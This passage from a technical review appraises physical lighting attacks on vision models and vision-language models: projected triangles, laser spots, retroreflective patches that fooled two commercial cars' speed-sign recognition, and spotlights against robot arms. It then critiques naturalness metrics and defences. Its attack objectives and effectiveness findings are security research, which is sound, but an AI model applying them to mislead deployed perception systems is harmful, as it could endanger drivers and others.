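*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* reports the strongest results for a local change. It tests MSLA on the same 300 COCO photographs, 80 labels and four CLIP models as the earlier experiments with ITA, which relights the whole photograph. It also tests the circles of Hsiao and colleagues and an attack that adds shadows. The table shows accuracy in percent.

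| Model | Original | Circles of light | Shadows | ITA | Coloured triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 94 | 84 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 97 | 82 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 97 | 95 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 93 | 79 | 51 | 11 |

The triangles reduced OpenAI CLIP's accuracy from 93% to 11%. The circles lowered the four models' accuracy by 0 to 3 points, and ITA lowered it by 14 to 51. The triangles' radius is at most 20% of the photograph's shorter side, so the largest possible triangle covers about 5% of a square photograph.

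However, these triangles differ from ordinary overexposure because they can have any colour, including black, and their opacity is 0.5. If the software uses standard alpha blending, as the paper's description suggests, the triangles can darken pixels and never clip them. The shadow attack, which only darkens, was also more effective than the circles against all four models. Some of MSLA's strength may therefore come from darkening, which a lamp cannot do. Repeating the test with triangles that can only brighten would show how much darkening contributes.

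MSLA was also allowed up to 10,000 queries per photograph, compared with 4,000 for ITA. The paper reports no accuracy for random triangles. In its tests, success was low below an opacity of 0.3, rose substantially at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7. Larger triangles also worked better.

The circles fool traffic sign classifiers much more effectively than they fool CLIP. One reason is that the sign classifiers are fragile. The circles' size relative to the image may be another. A circle with a radius of ten pixels, which Hsiao and colleagues use in an illustration, covers 31% of a 32 by 32 pixel image. Traffic signs also resemble each other more than most of the 80 COCO labels do, so a smaller change can make a classifier mistake one for another.

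The paper attributes part of MSLA's success to the score that its genetic algorithm minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(p+\epsilon) - H$$

Here p is the probability of the correct label, ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when the model spreads them evenly across all labels. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 44% when the score was p alone, to 31% when it was the logarithm of p, and to 29% when the entropy was added.

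The second version, which takes the logarithm, did better than the first on all four models, which is puzzling. The algorithm selects parents only by comparing their scores, and taking a logarithm never changes which of two scores is lower, so the two versions should perform equally well apart from chance. The runs may have differed in some other way. The paper also calls the second version "logit suppression", and if it used the logit instead of the logarithm of p, the two scores could rank triangles differently.

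The researchers showed the altered photographs to six larger models that answer questions about images. The share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, fell by 38 to 57 percentage points. OpenFlamingo's share dropped from 45% to 3%, which is surprisingly low because some of the questions have yes-or-no answers that a model could often guess without seeing the photograph.

They also projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them. The projected triangles fooled OpenAI CLIP, the most vulnerable model in the digital test, less often than some other models, and fooled EVA-CLIP, the most resistant model in that test, more often than some others. The paper reports these rates for individual videos, so the choice of objects may explain the reversal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a digital ranking carries over to real light.

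### Do spots hide evidence or add misleading features?

A light spot can make a classifier fail by hiding evidence for the right label or by resembling evidence for a wrong one. Suppose a network gives a stop sign a logit of 4.0 for "stop sign" and 3.0 for "yield sign", a margin of 1.0 for the right label. If a spot washes out the letters and lowers the first logit to 2.5, the margin falls to −0.5. If the spot instead resembles part of a yield sign and raises the second logit to 4.5, the margin is also −0.5. Both errors count equally toward the attack's success rate, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

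The wrong labels suggest that spots often add features. Hu and colleagues found that classifiers frequently labelled photographs with laser spots "hair slide", "bubble" or "petri dish". They also found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of hair slides contained shiny plastic crystals that resembled the spots. MSLA's triangles produced similar errors. Meta-CLIP labelled a bed "kite", and larger models described a swan as a kite and a tyre as a pink umbrella.

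"Kite" and "umbrella" are two of the 80 COCO labels, and both objects often contain coloured triangles. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, only about 2.5% would be one of these two. The paper gives examples without a count, but anyone with the model's outputs could easily check whether the two labels appear more often than that.

Spots can also cause errors without covering the object. Nichols and Jasper projected small squares of light onto scenes and observed that squares on the background could significantly change a classifier's output. The camera may have contributed by adjusting its colours in response to the light.

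*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) provides indirect evidence of how light patches mislead classifiers. Its defence repaints the affected areas, which improved the accuracy of three sign-recognition models by an average of 54.8%. Repainting cannot recover detail that the light erased, so the rest of the sign must often have contained enough evidence for the right label. But the repainting software may have learned what signs look like and filled in missing symbols, which would make the patches seem to hide less than they did.

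Hiding part of an image probably matters most when two labels differ only in a small detail. In one of the physical tests by Hsiao and colleagues, light changed the classifier's label for a sign from "general caution" to "right-of-way at the next intersection". Both signs are triangles with a red border and differ only in the symbol in the middle.

The MSLA paper presents heatmaps as evidence that the triangles distract CLIP. The maps show which parts of a photograph contributed most to a label, and after the attack they often highlighted a different area. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because if the maps explain whichever label the model currently gives, any change of label is likely to move the highlighted area, whether the triangle hid something or added something.

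A direct test would be to replace each spot that caused an error with a plain grey patch of the same shape. If the error remains, covering that part of the image was enough to cause it. If the correct label returns, the spot's colour or brightness was responsible. Moving the same spot to an empty part of the background would then show whether it can mislead the model on its own.

### Plain light as a control

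Even when light causes an error, the light's pattern may not matter. Nichols and Jasper tested this with ten toy figures, one for each CIFAR-10 class. They photographed each figure under normal room light, plain white light from a projector, and white light with one randomly placed square. They also used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm, to choose the square's position and colour.

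The network still recognised the car, bird, horse and ship with almost complete confidence under every kind of light. The table shows the average probability of the correct label for the other six figures.

| Figure | Room light | Plain white light | Random square | Optimised square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
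| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

Plain white light was about as effective as the optimised square for most figures, and slightly more effective for the cat and the frog. The average probability of the correct label across all six figures was 0.34 with white light, 0.33 with a random square and 0.32 with an optimised square. Without the white-light control, almost all of the drop would have seemed to come from optimising the square.

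The averages somewhat understate the effect of the optimised squares because they include all 200 photographs taken during the search, even the early attempts, whereas an attacker would use only the best square. For the dog, the lowest probability during the search was 0.12, compared with 0.39 across 20 photographs under white light. However, the lowest of 200 values tends to be lower than the lowest of 20 even if nothing else differs.

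The network's output in the experiment also varied widely with a figure's distance and orientation even without added light, so the researchers positioned each figure to get the highest possible score before they began. They used a small network trained on low-resolution images, which they describe as an easy target. A modern classifier might be less sensitive to white light, in which case optimising the pattern could make more difference.

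### Retroreflective patches and commercial cars

Position made a much greater difference in a related attack. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, studied retroreflective patches, which send light back towards its source. A patch on a traffic sign resembles the surrounding surface by day but looks bright to a car's camera when the headlights shine on it. The attacker changes the sign instead of supplying the light, so this is partly a sticker attack, but the camera still records a bright spot.

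In simulations with ten combinations of sign and recognition model, patches of random size and position succeeded in 0 to 24% of cases. Optimised patches succeeded in 80 to 100% for eight of the combinations, but were much less reliable for the other two. Size may explain some of the difference, since random patches could be smaller than the maximum allowed. The contrast with the projector experiment is still plausible, because the plain white light in that experiment covered the whole figure, while a patch affects only a small part of the sign.

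Tsuruoka and colleagues then tested the sign-recognition systems of two 2024 cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, with a 30 km/h speed-limit sign. Each car approached the sign 20 times. The Yaris's recognition rate fell from 95% for unaltered signs to 40% for altered ones, and the e-Note's fell from 90% to 25%. In one example, the e-Note displayed a limit of 60 km/h instead of 30.

The researchers report success rates of 60% for the Yaris and 75% for the e-Note, which include signs the cars might have missed anyway. With only 20 runs per car, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 36 to 81% and 51 to 91%. Both rates are below the 93% or more that the attack achieved on research models at longer distances. The researchers suggest that commercial systems store a recognised sign for a short time, so an attack has to work over many consecutive frames.

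According to the paper, earlier physical attacks on speed-limit signs had failed completely against commercial systems, so even the lower rates are notable. However, the cars were moving at only 5 km/h. The drop in recognition shows that bright patches can disrupt these systems, but the researchers did not repeat the runs with randomly placed patches, so it is unclear how much the optimised position contributed.

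## Do the altered images look natural?

Papers on lighting attacks use "natural" to mean four different things. A change is invisible if people cannot find it even with the original beside the altered image. An image is unsuspicious if a viewer who has never seen the original would take it for an ordinary photograph. The object is recognisable if people still name it correctly. An image is physically possible if some real combination of scene, light and camera could have produced it.

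The table gives plausible verdicts for four invented examples.

| Altered image | Invisible change | Unsuspicious | Recognisable | Physically possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with faint attack noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lighthouse with a moderate vignette | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop sign covered in laser spots | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Car at night, too dark to make out | No | Yes | No | Yes |

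The noisy image of the dog is unnatural only in being physically impossible, since no lamp or lens produces a pattern that follows a classifier's gradients. The night photograph could be real and would surprise nobody, but people can't identify the car in it.

*AVA* describes its vignettes as both realistic and "imperceptible to human", although it reports that stronger, more obvious vignettes fool classifiers more often. Sun and colleagues call their lightness shift "imperceptible" in a caption, but mainly argue that even large changes of light do not arouse suspicion. Showing that a change is invisible requires different evidence from showing that it looks natural. Researchers have to let people compare the altered image with the original, and neither paper did this.

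### What the quality scores measure

Both papers rely on automatic scores instead. BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE all start by comparing each pixel with its surroundings. If x is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 255, μ is the average brightness in a small window around it and σ is the standard deviation there, the normalised value is

$$m = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma+1}$$

In a clean photograph, the histogram of m usually has a bell-like shape, which blur, noise and compression distort. BRISQUE uses 18 numbers to describe this histogram and the histograms of products of neighbouring values. It repeats the calculation at half the image size, and a regression model fitted to human ratings converts the resulting 36 numbers into a score.

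NIQE computes the same 36 numbers for patches of the image and measures how far they are from those of undistorted photographs:

$$D = \sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{T}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the average features of the undistorted collection and the tested image, and the matrices Σ describe how the features vary together. PIQE divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and skips those with little variation in m. It checks the rest for noise and unnaturally flat edges, then averages the results.

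The normalisation removes most of a smooth lighting change. Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 in a window with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 19, so m = (120 − 100)/(19 + 1) = 1. A vignette that halves all the values in the window gives m = (60 − 50)/(9.5 + 1) = 0.95, a change of only 5%. A smooth vignette can therefore score well at almost any strength, as long as the darkened areas keep some texture. The scores also don't measure whether the lighting is consistent. An image can score well even if its left side is brighter while its shadows show that the lamp is on the right.

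Inverting an image only reverses the sign of each pixel's locally normalized brightness. The features in BRISQUE and NIQE do not depend on that sign, so the inverted image gets almost the same score as the original. This matters for the lightness attack, whose curves can reverse the order of light and dark. In tests by Sun and colleagues, allowing these reversals raised the average NIQE score only from 28.0 to 28.3 and improved PIQE from 14.7 to 14.0.

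LPIPS instead compares a neural network's responses to the altered image and the original. At each position in layer l, the network produces a list of responses, which LPIPS scales to length 1. If a and b are the scaled lists for the two images, the distance is

$$d = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(a^l_{hw}-b^l_{hw})\big\|^2$$

H and W are the height and width of the layer. The weights w come from experiments in which people chose which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. LPIPS therefore measures how visibly two images differ, not whether an image looks natural. Two photographs of the same scene, one with a much longer exposure, are both natural, but LPIPS still penalizes the difference between them. Faint attack noise gets a very low LPIPS score even though no camera would produce it.

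### Scores without a clean baseline

A score of 28 for an attacked photograph is hard to interpret without the original's score, but neither *AVA* nor Sun and colleagues report BRISQUE, NIQE or PIQE for their clean images. The table shows why clean scores matter, using the lightness paper's average scores for attacks on ResNet50. Lower is better in every column.

| Attack | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
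| Noise up to 2/255 | 0.005 | 8.1 | 47.5 |
| Momentum noise up to 4/255 | 0.051 | 4.3 | 30.4 |
| Lightness, order-preserving, both constraints | 0.039 | 13.5 | 25.6 |
| Lightness, full attack | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |

The momentum noise has better PIQE and NIQE scores than the fainter noise, although Sun and colleagues say that a careful viewer can find it. If the clean photographs score about 47 on NIQE, the momentum noise and the lightness attack both give considerably better scores than the originals. If they score about 25, nearly invisible noise worsens the NIQE score far more than visible noise does. Either result would make NIQE a poor guide to naturalness here, and the clean scores would show which is true. Of the two versions of the lightness attack, the full attack scores better on PIQE, while the order-preserving curves score better on LPIPS.

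The scores in *AVA* have similar problems. On CIFAR-10, per-pixel vignetting against ResNet50 has a better (lower) BRISQUE score (33.6) than the minimal changes of the Carlini-Wagner attack (41.4). On the larger DEV photographs, the same attack has the worst BRISQUE score of all seven attacks. The text of *AVA* nevertheless claims the lowest BRISQUE and NIQE scores for these images, 11 and 37.04, while its table lists 21.33 and 46.92. NIQE also normally uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels, nine times the area of a whole CIFAR-10 image, and *AVA* does not explain how it adapted the score.

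Sun and colleagues do compare 100 attacked photographs with their originals, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of images differ. The lightness attack has a discrepancy of 0.063, compared with 0.044 for faint noise and 0.075 to 0.690 for four other attacks without a norm limit. This is better evidence than a score on its own, but it describes the whole collection, so a few very strange images among the 100 could go unnoticed.

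### Vignettes, overexposure and suspicion

Papers disagree about whether vignettes look suspicious. *AVA* points out that photographers sometimes add them on purpose to draw attention to the centre, while Sun and colleagues object that they lower perceived quality. Neither tested this on people, and both could be right about different pictures. A 20% loss of light in the corners is easy to miss, and a strong vignette suits an artistic portrait. The same vignette would look odd in a passport photograph, or in a picture from a phone that corrects its lens automatically.

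Researchers also disagree about overexposure. Sun and colleagues list overexposure, underexposure and excessive saturation as the usual signs of an unnatural image, and they limit the range of lightness to avoid the first two. But many attacks with bright spots depend on overexposure. Clipped areas are common in real photographs, so it is physically possible. Whether it looks suspicious probably depends on whether the viewer can see a cause. A white disc in the middle of a traffic sign on a cloudy day has no obvious cause, unlike a white window in a dim room.

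Sun and colleagues' position is also hard to apply consistently. They defend tone curves that reverse light and dark by pointing to the complicated effects of real lamps, but that argument supports a bright spot at least as well.

### Does the viewer lack the original?

Sun and colleagues argue that viewers have no original for comparison. That is reasonable for a single photograph uploaded by a stranger, because the viewer cannot know how bright the room was or which lens the photographer used.

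The argument is much weaker for a fixed camera, because earlier frames show the same scene. Suppose a security camera has recorded a white corridor wall at an encoded value of 0.50 across the frame. A vignette that removes 36% of the light in the corners lowers the value there to 0.41 and leaves the centre at 0.50. Dividing the new frame by the average of earlier ones gives 0.82 in the corners and 1 in the centre, which reveals the vignette even if it looks harmless in a single frame.

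Comparing an image with earlier frames reveals some lighting changes more easily than others. Global changes and bright spots have ordinary causes, such as a cloud darkening the whole scene or a person switching on a lamp. A new vignette is harder to explain, because with a fixed lens one would normally appear between two frames only if the aperture opened in fading light. An attacker who controls the video could apply the same mask from the first frame onwards, but could not then tune it to each image.

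Some cameras have no human viewer at all. Naturalness then matters only if software checks for it or if someone reviews the images later.

### Human studies

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed that their attack was natural or hard to notice, but 11 of these ran no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on attacks without a norm limit include human tests, and judged that none of those tests gave statistically significant insights.

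In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to lighting. Their attack imitates rust, dirt and peeling paint on traffic signs, and they compared it with attacks that add laser beams or shadows. They showed 32 people ten groups of images and asked them to rate how realistic each image looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic).

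| Image | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| Simulated wear | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Simulated laser | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Simulated shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |

The ratings differed far more than chance would explain, and the two light-based attacks scored poorly. Shadows came last, which is surprising because real shadows fall on traffic signs every day. Irshad and colleagues observe that the simulated shadows often had simpler shapes than real ones, so the low rating probably reflects how the software drew them rather than how people judge shaded signs. Each group also included a real sign, which may have made the artificial images easier to spot. The participants were aged 23 to 35, and 17 had a background in computer vision, so they may have been unusually alert to manipulation. The study did not include vignettes or tone curves.

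Li and colleagues ran a larger test on painted patterns that hide cars from vision systems. Their 126 participants looked at simulated street scenes for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural of five attacks scored 2.77. The attacks did not use light, but they looked more natural in brighter scenes and at greater distances. The ranking of two attacks could reverse with the viewing angle, so testing in a single setting can give a misleading ranking. Scores from software trained on these ratings matched people's judgements 64% better than scores from the best software trained on ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, which is another reason to doubt the standard quality scores.

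*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked a simpler question and got very different results. To imitate real conditions, it showed 130 people each image on its own and asked whether it was "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of images with camouflaged patterns, 77.3% of those with pixel noise and 19.0% of those with a conspicuous patch. The reported comparison doesn't include unaltered photographs, so we can't tell whether 80.7% is close to the rate for real images.

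*SCOOTER* (2025) presents a framework for testing how people respond to attacks without a norm limit, a broad class that includes lighting attacks. It concludes from more than 30,000 ratings that people can easily distinguish authentic images from attacked ones, contrary to earlier claims. This is strong evidence against assuming that such attacks are invisible, but a result for the whole class does not show whether people would notice a mild vignette.

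### Does industry care?

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, asked whether an attack has to be hard to see to be dangerous. They built an attack called AdvColor, which shines plainly visible coloured light on a printed portrait so that a face-recognition system accepts it as a live person. They then surveyed people in industry, mostly algorithm and testing engineers, about several kinds of attack.

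The respondents worried more about visible attacks than about faint noise. Attacks without a norm limit were considered more harmful by 78% of them and easier to carry out by 98%. All of them agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening. The paper's text reports 40 respondents, but its table of their ages and jobs adds up to 50. The correct number is probably 50, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 50 but not out of 40.

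The survey suggests that visible attacks can worry companies because they are cheap, especially where nobody watches the camera, as at many automatic doors. It does not show that visibility is unimportant, because respondents compared whole types of attack that also differed in cost and difficulty. To isolate visibility, the researchers would have had to describe two equally cheap and effective attacks, one obvious and one subtle. Cao and colleagues also told respondents how well each attack had performed, and more than half still warned against underestimating faint noise. In a small test with randomly chosen colours, the light fooled two commercial systems in only 10.6% and 3.2% of photographs.

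The same paper shows another weakness of automatic scores. AdvColor replaces a portrait's original colours with a single tint, yet the average face-quality score fell only from 0.606 to 0.595. The score measures how useful a face image is for recognition, and the attack's search is explicitly designed to keep it high. A high score is therefore partly a result of the search and is little evidence that a tinted face looks natural.

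### What a sound human test would need

A convincing study would test each claim separately. Participants would compare the original and altered images side by side to test whether the change is visible. They would view single images, without knowing how many were altered, to test whether the change looks suspicious. They would name the object before learning the classifier's answer to test whether it is still recognisable. The study should use only images that fool the classifier, because alterations that fail may be milder.

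A study of adversarial vignettes needs both unaltered photographs and ordinary vignettes of the same strength as controls. Suppose people find 30% of the adversarial vignettes suspicious and 5% of the unaltered photographs. If they also find 28% of the ordinary vignettes suspicious, tuning the vignette to fool the classifier has added almost nothing, but if they find only 6% suspicious, the tuning has made the images look strange. For overexposed spots, the matching control would be real photographs with lamps, windows and reflections.

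A study with few ratings can also easily miss a real difference, so *SCOOTER* sets a margin of ±0.2 for calling a change imperceptible. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, similar to that in the traffic-sign study, researchers would need about 780 independent ratings of each kind of image to have a 90% chance of confirming that two equally natural sets differ by less than 0.2, at the usual 5% error rate. The traffic-sign study collected 320 ratings of each kind, which was enough to expose crude lasers and shadows but would be too few to show that a subtle vignette looks as natural as a real one.

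The participants should also resemble the people who would see the images in practice, such as doctors for retinal photographs and security staff for surveillance video. The security staff should be able to see earlier frames if they could at work. Even a careful human study cannot establish that an image is physically possible, because people accept many pictures that no camera could take. To establish that, researchers would have to reproduce the altered image with a real lamp or lens, or show that a calibrated camera model can generate it.

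## What protects a classifier against changed lighting?

A defender can correct an image's lighting before classifying it, or train the classifier on images with altered lighting. Another option is purification, where software estimates both the original image and the change made to it. For some simple changes, a defender can also prove that the classifier's label will stay the same.

A convincing test of the first three needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and searches for a harmful image with it in place. Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph when its brightness falls to 70%, and after retraining mislabels it only at 60%. If a tester reuses the image at 70%, the defence appears to work, but an attacker who repeats the search finds the error at 60%. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency noise overcame JPEG compression because they ran the search with the compression switched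 on.

### Correcting the light

A defender who knows the mask can reverse it by dividing each pixel value by the mask value at that pixel. For example, a mask value of 0.64 turns a pixel value of 153 into 97.9, which the file rounds to 98, and 98 / 0.64 gives 153 again after rounding. Rounding introduces some error, which can reach two levels where the mask keeps only a quarter of the original value.

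However, the defender does not know the attacker's mask, and measuring the camera's lens does not help against a mask applied after the picture was taken. The defender has to estimate the change from the picture, where a dark corner may be part of the scene.

*AVA* tests a correction of this kind with Zero-DCE, a neural network that brightens dark photographs. For each pixel value x, the network chooses a setting a between −1 and 1 and applies the curve

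$$x' = x + a\,x\,(1-x)$$

several times in a row. With a = 0.5, one application raises a value of 0.30 to 0.405. The table shows the accuracy of four networks on Tiny ImageNet, in percent, when the attack is the per-pixel version of vignetting.

| Network | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Attacked images after Zero-DCE | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.06 | 19.72 | 29.40 | 21% |
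| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.83 | 4.47 | 12.96 | 16% |
| DenseNet121 | 65.33 | 14.60 | 24.81 | 20% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 49.40 | 0.71 | 10.24 | 20% |

*AVA*'s conclusion that the attack is robust against methods that correct intensity and vignetting is too broad, because it rests on one program, Zero-DCE, which was not designed to remove vignetting. Zero-DCE's training favours settings that vary smoothly across the image, so it can lighten a dark corner but leaves most of the fine differences between neighbouring pixels. The per-pixel attack can use those differences. A test on the four-number version, whose mask is smooth, would give better evidence about vignetting.

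The experiment also lacks a control that runs the unaltered images through Zero-DCE to measure how many errors the correction causes. Zero-DCE changes every photograph it processes, and these networks were not trained on its output, so the correction may cause some of the remaining errors.

The attacker in this test did not adapt to the defense either. Zero-DCE is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and tune the vignette so that it still fools the classifier after correction. Accuracy against such an attacker would probably be lower than 29.40%.

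### Why clipped detail stays lost

Darkening moves pixel values closer together but leaves most of them distinct, while clipping makes different values equal. If a lamp doubles the light on two surfaces with linear values of 0.6 and 0.9, the file stores 1 for both. A correction that works on each pixel separately gives both the same output, so it cannot restore the difference between them. Zero-DCE's curve leaves both at 1, because its added term is zero at x = 1 for every setting of a.

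Repainting software can fill an overexposed area with plausible detail, but that detail may be wrong. If the first digit of a 50 speed-limit sign is washed out, the software could restore it as 30 or 80, giving the classifier a clear image of the wrong sign.

The detail has to come from another measurement, such as a second, shorter exposure taken at the same moment. That exposure would record the two surfaces at different values, as long as it did not clip too. Phones that merge several exposures already do something similar.

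### Training on changed light

Training on changed light can mean two procedures. In data augmentation, the trainer alters the training images at random or with a fixed set of changes. In adversarial training, the trainer searches for the most harmful change to each image, using the network's current weights w, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the result:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p \in P} J\big(f_w(T(x,p)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

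The symbol E stands for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the lighting attack, so the attack adapts as the classifier trains. Searching for the attack with ten gradient steps makes each training step take roughly eleven times as much computation.

In *ALA*, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet50 on a mixture of 6,000 images generated with their lightness attack and 6,000 original ImageNet photographs. This raised its accuracy on the lightness corruptions in ImageNet-C from 58.93% to 62.01%, which means about 7.5% fewer errors.

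This gain on random changes is modest, and it is unclear how much of it came from the attack, because fine-tuning on the same photographs with random lightness curves might have helped just as much. The experiment also does not show whether the fine-tuned network resists the lightness attack. The 6,000 images exploited weaknesses in the old weights, and fine-tuning can remove those weaknesses and create others. Running the attack again on the fine-tuned network would test this.

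Jain and colleagues trained on images altered with their illumination masks. They altered 80% of the training images, using ten masks at strengths from −1.2 to 1.2, and left the rest unchanged. They left out Masks 6 and 7, which darken the centre most heavily at negative strengths, because they resemble Mask 8. They also replaced Mask 12 with a variant that darkens two diagonally opposite quarters.

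The paper reports relative gains, which can be large when the starting accuracy is low. For Mask 9 on Tiny ImageNet, the new training raised ResNet18's accuracy by 503%, but the mask had first reduced it to 15% of its original level. The table combines the reported falls and gains to show ResNet18's accuracy under each mask as a share of its accuracy on unaltered images before the new training. The test strength is −1.4, slightly beyond the range in the training set.

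| Mask | In the training set | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ramp from one corner | Yes | 91% | 95% | 67% | 88% |
| 5, dark corners | Yes | 87% | 95% | 46% | 84% |
| 8, dark centre | Yes | 90% | 97% | 47% | 89% |
| 9, stripes | Yes | 45% | 95% | 15% | 88% |
| 7, darker centre | No | 68% | 86% | 26% | 70% |
| 6, darkest centre | No | 33% | 56% | 10% | 37% |

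Training the network on masks almost removed the damage from those masks, most clearly for the stripes. However, the network may have learned only to ignore those particular stripes. Testing it on stripes of another width or direction would show whether it had learned anything more general.

Masks 6 and 7, the two outside the training set, are more like the training masks than they appear. At this strength, Mask 7 is Mask 8 darkened uniformly by a further 70 grey levels, and Mask 6 is Mask 8 darkened uniformly by a further 132. The network had been trained on both the pattern and uniform darkening, yet protection weakened as the extra darkening increased. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because training cannot recover detail that Mask 6 has turned black.

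The masks are fixed, so the test had no adaptive attacker. It could include one by choosing, for each photograph, whichever of the 264 versions is worst for the retrained network.

For traffic signs, Hsiao and colleagues report that adversarial training with images from their light simulator substantially lowers the attack's success rate. A fair test has to repeat the search on the retrained classifier, because reusing the circles of light that fooled the old one would make the new one look safer than it is. The original tests allowed 40 to 400 queries per sign, so repeating the search would take little effort. The training also relies on simulated light, which may look different from a real flashlight's.

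The generalized adversarial training of Hsiung and colleagues follows the formula above most closely, running their combined attack on the network throughout training. The researchers then attacked the trained networks using the networks' own gradients, so the attack was adapted to the defence. These networks resisted the combined changes better than networks trained only against pixel noise. This is the best-tested of these training defences, but its protection is for global changes within set limits, so there is no particular reason to expect it to resist a vignette or a bright spot.

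### The cost in colour

A network can become robust to a change by ignoring whatever the change affects. If training images appear in every possible tint, colour no longer helps the network classify them, and the network may stop using colour even in normal light.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* examines this problem in robots, mainly using SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. On one set of simulated tasks, the model without a defence completed 81.2% under normal light, 15.4% under random spotlights and none under an optimised spotlight. The researchers then trained a second version on images with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness and hue, including hue shifts all the way around the colour wheel. This version completed 79.4% of the tasks under normal light and 78.8% under the optimised spotlight, so the defence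 seemed to barely reduce performance under normal light.

To test whether the retrained model still used colour, the researchers removed all colour from the input. The undefended model's success rate fell to 0% on two sets of simulated tasks and to 10% on a third. The retrained model did about as well as before, with success rates of 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%.

The defended model's success on grey images is weaker evidence that it had discarded colour than the researchers suggest. Its training included random changes to saturation that went down to zero, so it had already been trained on nearly grey images. A model that can classify images without colour may still use colour when it is present. The undefended model may have failed because grey images were unlike its training data.

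An experiment with a real robot arm gives better evidence. In one task, the arm had to pick up a red ball, the only ball present. In another, it had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. The researchers also tested ChromaGuard, a form of training that varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not hue. The table shows success rates in percent, from 40 trials per condition with one ball and 80 with two.

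| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two colours, normal light | Two colours, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 67.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All properties, including hue | 77.5 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 | 88.8 |

Training with changed hue protected the robot when colour did not matter. When the task depended on colour, the success rate under normal light dropped by 30 percentage points, to 39 correct choices in 80 trials. The robot took the ball of the wrong colour in another 37 trials, while the undefended robot did so only twice. The trained robot was still good at picking up balls, but it seems to have chosen between them almost at random.

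ChromaGuard avoided this loss, which shows that a classifier can become robust to light and still tell colours apart. In further tests of ChromaGuard variants, none that left hue unchanged took the wrong colour under normal light. Narrowing the ranges for brightness and saturation lowered the success rate under the spotlight from 88.8% to 45.0%, and keeping brightness fixed lowered it to 60.0%. Leaving hue unchanged seems to preserve colour discrimination, while wide changes to the other properties provide much of the robustness.

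Red and pink are a harder pair, because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard does vary. It still succeeded in 82.5% of trials under normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In all 11 failures under the spotlight, it chose the wrong colour.

The evidence for the trade-off comes mostly from this one model. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second model, π0.5, which was already poor at telling the balls apart. Its success rate in the two-colour task under normal light was 47.5% without a defence, 40.0% after training with changed hue and 51.3% with ChromaGuard. Each rate comes from 80 trials, so the differences are too small to interpret. The researchers suspect that π0.5's difficulty with colour comes from its earlier training.

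It is also unclear how hard the researchers tried to defeat the defended robots. For the physical tests, they generated several spotlights in simulation and chose the one that worked best on the real setup. In simulation, the optimised spotlight harmed the hue-trained model no more than random light did on two of the three sets of tasks, and only two points more on the third. The search may have failed to find a more harmful light because none existed, or because it was optimising against the undefended model. The study also does not cover light that changes during a task, including light that responds to the robot's movements.

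Classifiers may face the same trade-off. Hsiung and colleagues' attack can also shift hue around the whole colour wheel, so training against it could make a network rely less on colour. Average accuracy may not reveal the loss if few classes depend on colour. A tester could measure accuracy on pairs of classes that differ mainly in colour, such as ripe and unripe fruit, before and after this training.

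### Estimating the image and the change together

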